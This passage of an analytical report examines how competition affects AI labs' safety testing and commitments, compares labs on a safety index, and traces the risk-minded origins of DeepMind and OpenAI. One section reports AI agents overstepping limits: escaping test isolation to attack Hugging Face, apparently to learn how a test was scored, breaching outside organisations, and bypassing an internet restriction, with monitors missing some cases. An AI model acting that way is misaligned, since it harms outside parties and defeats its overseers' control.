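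| Airlines under common rules (case history) | Safer over time despite competition | Hardly, so regulators checked | A model for common rules, with many small failures to learn from |
| Boeing's response to Airbus (case history) | Lower | No | Close on rushed development and self-testing, but only one case |

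## Whether competition has shortened testing and weakened commitments at AI labs

Nobody has records on AI labs comparable to the 28 million emissions tests from New York's garages. Labs publish their safety policies and release dates, but the public learns how long they test their models mostly from staff who speak anonymously. Unless a lab has given competition as its reason for a change, the claim that competition caused it is nearly always an inference.

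### How long labs test

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which repeats the report's main figures, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and sometimes less than a week for later models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough.

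Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), summarised the same article, so this is still one newspaper's report. Eight sources are stronger evidence than one, but outsiders can't check who they were or which models they had worked on. City AM links the cut to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, though the people who run tests may not know why executives chose a release date.

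Going from six months to one week would be a cut of about 96 percent, but that figure compares the longest testing period with the shortest, and an entirely new model with what may have been a small update. Some machine-written wikis also give percentages for how far testing time has fallen across the industry, but those figures have no traceable study behind them and are not reliable evidence.

Publication dates are easier to verify. Labs usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each model to describe its tests, safeguards and known risks, but sometimes the card comes late. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025 and published the system card on February 25. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March, about three weeks before publishing its model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card,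 saying it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can examine the test results. The delay doesn't prove that the testing was rushed, because a lab may finish its tests on time and write them up slowly.

In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2, a model that anyone can download and that is nearly as capable as the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that the model's system card didn't mention any safety tests before release, though DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them. Transformer also pointed out that the omission gives American companies an argument for cutting corners on safety, since dangerous models would exist anyway.

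### "Code red"

Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Transformer reported that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response about two weeks later. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Google had declared its own "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

A rival's launch can evidently change a lab's priorities within weeks. It is unclear whether testing suffered, because OpenAI has not published when it had planned to release GPT-5.2 before the alarm or how long its testers had before and after the plan changed.

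### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Most frontier labs have a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Several of these policies let the lab relax its rules if a rival is less careful.

OpenAI added such a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic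 damage.

Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 10, 8 and 3. Under clauses like OpenAI's, the first two could drop to anything above 3, so the least careful lab sets a floor for the others. The condition on overall risk limits the drop further, but less than it seems to, because each lab can truthfully argue that it adds little to an existing danger, even though several such additions together come to a lot.

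In its own framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt the protocols if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy has contained an exception of this kind since 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how it grew, and the OpenAI clause fits into the same sequence:

| Policy | When the lab may hold itself to less | What it must do |
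|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its rules only if AI helps to prevent the catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
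| Anthropic, February 2026 | When it has no significant lead and cannot show that all close rivals have strong safeguards | Publish its reasoning, with board approval if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks |

At Anthropic the exception covered an emergency in 2023. By 2026 it covered the ordinary condition of a close race.

Policies can also fail by leaving out what a lab would do in the hardest case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about models at the framework's highest level, Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its coming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite does not necessarily weaken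 the framework. It followed a breach by OpenAI's own models, and the company announced other changes to its safety practices at the same time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improve faster than safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

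Anthropic made smaller retreats before the large one. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Later that month it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company the same day. Anthropic did not mention competition when it explained the May change. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users misusing an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees.

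Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security that could withstand much better-resourced attackers.

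Promises to delay survive in an appendix, and apply only to "highly capable" models. By Anthropic's working definition, such a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. What Anthropic promises then depends on its rivals:

| Rivals' position | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
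| All that have one, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| At least one cannot, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The promise in the middle row is a sensible strategy for a coordination game, but one careless rival is enough to cancel it, so having more competitors directly weakens the commitment. If each close rival independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the promise would hold 64 percent of the time with two rivals and 33 percent with five.

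The rewrite also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It must publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other labs' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. It promises to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that costs no more, but doesn't commit to delaying while it does so. Anthropic issued three further versions by May 26, and the April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the appendix on competitors.

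### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for weakening this commitment, which labs rarely do. It argued that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic gave up the promise because of competition it expected, so the episode is not evidence that a rival had already forced it to release something dangerous.

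Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments or other labs to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, RAND says that the strongest security in its classification, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" for a company.

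Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the protections required by the old promise ready by then without something like a pause, possibly of several years. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company enormous damage, and he felt heavy pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

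Anthropic was testing its own model and could lose business if the model failed, so it had a reason to pass it. A strict promise can therefore bias the test that triggers it. One remedy is to weaken the promise, as Anthropic did, and another is to have someone else run the test. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted significant parts of the report.

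### The critics and the replies

Many people had taken the old policy for a binding promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing it that way on more than a dozen occasions. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, that exceptions for reckless rivals had been part of the idea from the start, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the change as a question of trust.

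Other commenters pointed to financial interests. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. A financial interest is a good reason to want people without one to check an argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. After a closer reading, they came to favour the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They still worried that other labs would use the rewrite as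 an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

How much was lost in the change depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, and nobody tested that. But the old promise had effects short of a pause. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons are stronger than they would have been without something like it. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether self-graded goals will motivate the company as much.

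### Growth and the stock market

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, according to figures in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In November it became the first frontier lab to list as a standalone company. It priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and the banks then exercised their full option to buy another 147 million. The share sales and $26 billion of private placements raised roughly $118 billion before fees.

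That much money gives a lab some freedom because it doesn't have to impress private investors with its next launch to keep going, although much of the cash will probably go on chips. Outside shareholders also can't outvote the founders.

The pressure comes instead from employees' shareholdings and from investors. Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and the value of their shares now changes every trading day. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at $19.8 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall would cost him about $2 billion. Launches matter a great deal to investors. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI, while raising money that autumn, had pointed to faster growth since the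 release of GPT-6 Astra.

Owning shares in a rival can also slightly reduce a company's incentive to compete with it. Google's parent company owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic, so for every $100 of profit that Anthropic takes from Google, Google's owners get almost $10 back.

Karnofsky had been pressing for the February rewrite for most of a year by the time reports appeared in December 2025 that Anthropic was preparing to list, so the dates don't support the idea that the listing caused it. The prospect of a listing may still have made the rewrite easier to approve. Restraint also remained possible after the listing. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But that was one decision, made just after the listing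 had brought in money. Pausing would be harder if a rival were clearly ahead and the share price were falling.

### Other explanations

Greater efficiency may explain why testing has become shorter, but it doesn't explain why the Financial Times' sources described fewer resources and less thorough work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. If software can do the same work much faster, a shorter test needn't be a worse one. Some tests, however, can't be sped up much. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish, so testing falls behind even though nobody has shortened it.

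Testing may also have shortened because models changed in smaller steps. A lab might replace one big release a year, tested for 26 weeks, with six small updates, tested for three weeks each. It would spend less time testing each release but would still test for 18 weeks a year. In 2024, Anthropic made a related change when it began to require a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements instead of three. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. Competition may still be part of the cause, because a lab may release small updates often to keep up with its rivals.

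A change in how leaders see the risks explains some decisions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This explanation fits Anthropic's rewrite poorly, since the company expected dangerous capabilities soon and still recommended strict safeguards for everyone.

Falling government pressure fits the dates better. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and the Financial Times story appeared less than three months later. Anthropic listed the political climate among its own reasons. But California, New York and the European Union have since moved to make large developers publish safety frameworks, so pressure to disclose has increased, even though a compulsory pause has become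 less likely. The effects of government and competition are also hard to separate, because a lab would have less to fear from careless rivals if the law applied to those rivals too.

### Evidence in the other direction

Labs now publish more about their tests than they did in 2023. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, two years later, was about 120. A lab that was cutting all its safety work would be unlikely to write more about it, although a longer card doesn't necessarily describe better testing, and newer models have more abilities to test. Outside testing has also become more organised. In December 2025, METR, RAND and other groups launched the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard sets minimum requirements for independence, access and transparency in evaluations.

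Customers have not punished caution much. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, and its revenue multiplied in the following year. After it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, as Axios reported. But those customers were rewarding a public stand on surveillance and weapons, and could not see how long anyone had tested the model.

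### Data that would separate the causes

For each release, a lab could record when the final version was ready, when each test began and ended, how many hours people and machines spent on it, and how the planned launch date moved. The competing explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Competition | Tests shorten and launch dates move forward after a rival's release |
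| Better tools | Shorter tests still catch as many deliberately planted faults |
| Smaller steps | Tests stay long for models with large gains in capability |
| Less concern about risk | Leaders' written estimates of risk fall before tests shorten |
| Less government pressure | Tests shorten everywhere after a political change, even at labs with no close rival |

The samples would be small. Suppose that testing times typically vary by about three weeks from one release to the next, and that a rival's launch shortens them by two weeks. Researchers would need about 35 releases that came soon after a rival's launch, and 35 other releases, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several labs would have to pool their records, including the launch plans they now keep secret from one another.

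## How labs with large safety teams compare with those without

If only commercially driven labs built frontier AI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would be among them. Their current practices show what companies do about safety when it is not a central aim. On most public measures, they do less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The difference comes partly from the work of safety teams and partly from the way the measures are made.

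### Published research and reported tests

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The other columns here come from the evidence that the experts saw:

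| Company | Overall grade | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Reported tests for biological and cyber dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 46 | 5.7 | Detailed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 28 | 5.4 | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 40 | 5.6 | Detailed |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 9 | 4.7 | Detailed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | 0 | 0 | One cyber score, no risk assessment |
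| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | 4 | 0.5 | None |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0 | 1.0 | Scores, no risk level |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0 | 0 | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The paper count extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch. It includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, and leaves out system cards and work on capabilities. The top three labs published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90 percent. Anthropic's lead is recent, as Google DeepMind published 24 papers to Anthropic's 18 in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Anthropic published 20, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI published nine each. The count weights minor and major papers equally and leaves out unpublished work.

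The institute also asked how many technical people worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but didn't give their size. The belief that some labs have much larger safety teams is therefore based mostly on what those teams publish.

In the last column, "detailed" means a company describes what it tested, how it tested it and what it concluded. Anthropic, for example, had 11 experts in biology and chemistry test Claude Opus 4.7 for dangerous help, and decided the model needed at least its ASL-3 safeguards. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 gives test scores in both areas but does not assign the model a risk level. The card also has no data on whether the model could speed up AI research, one of the "gaping holes" a reviewer found in xAI's testing.

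Even the leading labs mostly check their own safety tests. The reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of these tests at any company. OpenAI told the institute that no outside evaluator had continuous access to its model for more than about three weeks before release, and that outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model.

### How models resist misuse

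Outside tests can compare labs without relying on what they choose to report. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used publicly known tricks to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests and the American models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

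CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as its main competitor in AI, so a second opinion is useful. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every area tested. Openness alone doesn't explain the difference CAISI found, because the American models in its comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

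These results are the best evidence that effort on safety changes how a model behaves, since every model faced the same kinds of request. But they compare only one Chinese developer with two American labs, and do not cover xAI or Meta. They also measure whether a model refuses bad requests from people, not whether it pursues bad goals of its own.

### DeepSeek since version 3.2

DeepSeek released v3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. The publication Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that later models were a greater concern. A developer that doesn't test its models may not notice when one becomes dangerous, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the decision to release it matters more than how well it refuses harmful requests.

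DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute again found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers, which makes the earlier omission look like normal practice.

DeepSeek may have tested V4 privately, since Chinese regulations require security assessments before companies offer AI services to the public, and the authorities can suspend a service that doesn't comply. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier dangers, so a developer could obey the law without testing for them. DeepSeek does give outside researchers the model itself and saved versions from different stages of its training, which closed American labs rarely do.

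### xAI and Grok's images

xAI does more than DeepSeek on paper. It has a frontier safety policy with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it publishes some test results. But the index's reviewers found no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold, and nobody with defined authority to make that decision. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The clearest harm came from Grok's image generation. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale and to make nude pictures of real people, including minors. This was a failure of ordinary product safety, and the tests that frontier safety policies call for, on weapons, hacking and AI research, would not have caught it.

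xAI didn't prevent this harm in time, even though it was so visible and embarrassing that a purely commercial lab should have prevented it just to protect its reputation. As with the lenient emissions tests in New York, customers got what they wanted at other people's expense. xAI's legal form gave no protection either. It became a benefit corporation in 2023, dropped that status in May 2024, and was still claiming it in court a year later.

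In the index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh within about six months. For the first time, it had not answered the institute's survey, so part of the fall may reflect the missing response rather than worse conduct. One company with an unusual owner is also a poor guide to commercial labs in general.

### Where the ranking breaks down

Meta is as commercial as xAI but moved in the other direction, rising from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller safety policy in April 2026 and released a long report on the risks of its model Muse Spark. Meta found that the model met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower after adding them. Its whistleblowing policy scores only a point below Anthropic's, although the reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from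 criticising it.

Meta's reasons aren't clear. The reviewers noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. California's SB 53 may also have played a part. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If the law is the reason, much of this reporting would continue without safety-focused labs, provided the law still existed.

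Google DeepMind belongs to an advertising company and has no special legal structure, but only Anthropic has published more safety research. So commercial ownership doesn't rule out a serious safety programme. Google bought a lab that already had its own mission, though, and might not have built the same programme from nothing.

The labs at the top have also been accused of causing harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that hit a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's model, but that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

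### Models that reached outside systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real outside systems without authorisation during tests or training. These are the four companies in the index with detailed reports on dangerous capabilities, so having people who test for such capabilities was evidently not enough to prevent these incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best-documented case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skills, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

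The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Its safety staff therefore neither prevented the attack nor found it first. OpenAI already had an automated system that monitored the work and reasoning of its internal coding agents and alerted staff to suspicious behaviour. But OpenAI had described that system as covering standard coding work, and the agents in July were taking a hacking test.

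Three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. Either nobody noticed the earliest breach for some time, or the company waited to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

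Detection worked better in a later case at OpenAI. On September 20, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by September 25 it had reported the incident and paused other work on its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

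| Incident | Prevented? | Who detected it? | When did the lab disclose its role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | No | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI a week after the attack ended | After the victim had disclosed the attack |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | No | Unclear | At least three months after the first tests involved |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot, September | No | OpenAI | Within five days |

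The table suggests that in the summer of 2026 the labs with the most safety staff were better at investigating such events than at preventing them. It can't show how often safety teams succeed, because the attacks they prevent seldom become public.

The testing also created some of the danger. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three breaches happened while the labs were measuring what their models could do. A lab that never tests hacking skills can't have this kind of accident, but its customers may be the ones who discover what the model can do.

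The problem also did not clearly shrink from one model to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute ran two OpenAI models through simulated tasks with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rise may partly reflect skill, since a more capable model succeeds at more of the attacks it tries.

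Such behaviour isn't limited to American labs. The index's reviewers thought that Alibaba, which has published only four safety papers, dealt properly with an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

### Why the gap between labs isn't the effect of safety-focused labs

The difference between the top three labs and the others could overstate or understate how much safety the world would lose if only commercial labs remained.

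Most of the labs that do little safety work also have less capable models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. A developer has less reason to test models that can't yet do much damage. If commercial labs led the field, governments and large customers would probably demand more safety work from them, as Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark suggest. In this respect, the current gap in safety effort between labs overstates how far that effort would fall without safety-focused labs.

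But being behind can't explain all of it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before V4, after deciding that the model needed the safeguards it reserves for "High" capability. DeepSeek released V4, a model of roughly the same overall level, without reporting any tests for the dangers those safeguards address. The comparison is rough, because two models with equal average scores can differ in biology or hacking. The same neglect would also do more damage at the frontier than eight months behind it, so the gap understates the danger of neglecting safety.

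Other labs can reuse what the leaders publish, including test designs and ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. This makes commercial labs look safer than they would if nobody had done that work, so the gap between them and safety-focused labs understates what the safety-focused labs contribute. The size of the bias depends on how much other labs borrow, and from whom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all use virology questions from SecureBio, which is not an AI lab. Those questions might exist in much the same form without any safety-focused lab.

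If researchers who care about safety choose to work at Anthropic, its output reflects who they are as well as what the company lets them do. Anthropic published 36 percent of the papers in the index's count. If, for example, half of those papers would have been written at other labs had Anthropic not existed, its absence would have reduced the total by 18 percent. The gap between labs therefore exaggerates Anthropic's contribution if its staff would have worked at other labs, though by less if many of them would have stayed out of AI or lacked the time and computing power to do the same research.

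Comparisons of incidents are biased the other way, against labs that look hard for failures. If two labs' models each misbehave seriously ten times in a year, and one lab detects and publishes eight cases while the other detects and publishes two, the more careful lab appears four times as dangerous. Counting the incidents of 2026 would therefore understate how useful safety-focused labs are.

Indices have the opposite fault, since they reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. In its score for whistleblowing policies, missing information counts as zero. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Rewarding openness is partly the purpose, because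 the institute wants to put companies' reputations under pressure by making their practices visible. Mistral, which came last and didn't answer the survey, objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The letter grades give a rough idea of how much disclosure matters. The top three companies average about 2 points more than the other six in risk assessment, information sharing and governance, where the experts relied heavily on what companies had published. They average only 1.4 points more in current harms, which draws more on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Alibaba and Z.ai got a C− in that category, one step below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got and well above Meta's grade. Disclosure therefore seems to widen the gap but not to explain all of it. The top four companies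 stay in the same order even without the information sharing grades.

If a commercial lab took a safety-focused lab's place, the effect on safety would also depend on which commercial lab it was. Meta's overall grade is 0.69 points below Google DeepMind's, and xAI's is 0.67 points below Meta's. By this measure, replacing Meta with xAI would reduce safety about as much as replacing Google DeepMind with Meta.

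## Whether people worried about AI risk started and sped up the race

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders or early backers who thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Some critics argue that without those people the race would have started years later. Testing this claim requires checking whether each event in the history changed when an advance happened or only who made it.

### DeepMind's first investors

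When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, most researchers thought general AI was too remote a goal for a company. Legg believed general AI could threaten human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was among the first to warn of this danger, introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later bought a stake of about 1 percent. He explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He now thinks the plan failed.

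Tallinn's strategy only makes sense if investors who cared less about safety would have funded DeepMind without him. In that case the lab would have existed anyway, and his investment changed who owned the shares. If nobody else would have funded it, he helped the lab start sooner. In 2010 few ordinary investors would back a company with no product and such a distant goal, so the early money probably did make a difference. Sam Altman also thinks it did, and in a February 2023 Twitter post he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

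It is harder to name an advance that came sooner as a result. The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, which convinced big companies that neural networks worked, came from the University of Toronto. Google had started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, the year before. DeepMind specialised in systems that learn by trial and error, often in games, and did not lead the way on large language models. Its clearest effect on the race was to frighten the people who founded OpenAI.

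### OpenAI as an answer to Google

OpenAI's founders stated their motive in emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its replies. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman tells Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he writes, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that November he suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

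OpenAI's founders most feared that AGI would have a single owner. Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Greg Brockman argued in 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check. Someone who fears monopoly will see an extra competitor as protection, but in most formal models of the race it increases the danger. A correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI away might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the lab could become less open later, and that sharing research helped with recruitment in the meantime.

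OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals from the day OpenAI launched. That morning, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team, and OpenAI raised its founders' salaries by $100,000 to $275,000. By February 2016, Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

Without OpenAI, most of these researchers would have worked at Google, Facebook or a university. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, more than four times his OpenAI salary. An ordinary start-up with the same budget could hardly have hired that team, so OpenAI's mission was an important reason they joined.

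OpenAI was also short of money. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, but as a nonprofit OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, by the company's own account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). About a fifth of that total was a $30 million grant recommended by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a foundation concerned with AI risk and later joined Anthropic.

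The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* reports that the verdict took less than two hours. The emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted in 2015 than anything they say now. But both sides had reasons to publish the emails that helped them, and talk of safety was partly a way to recruit.

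So OpenAI's founding clearly changed who built advanced AI. Whether it changed the date depends on what the lab did next.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

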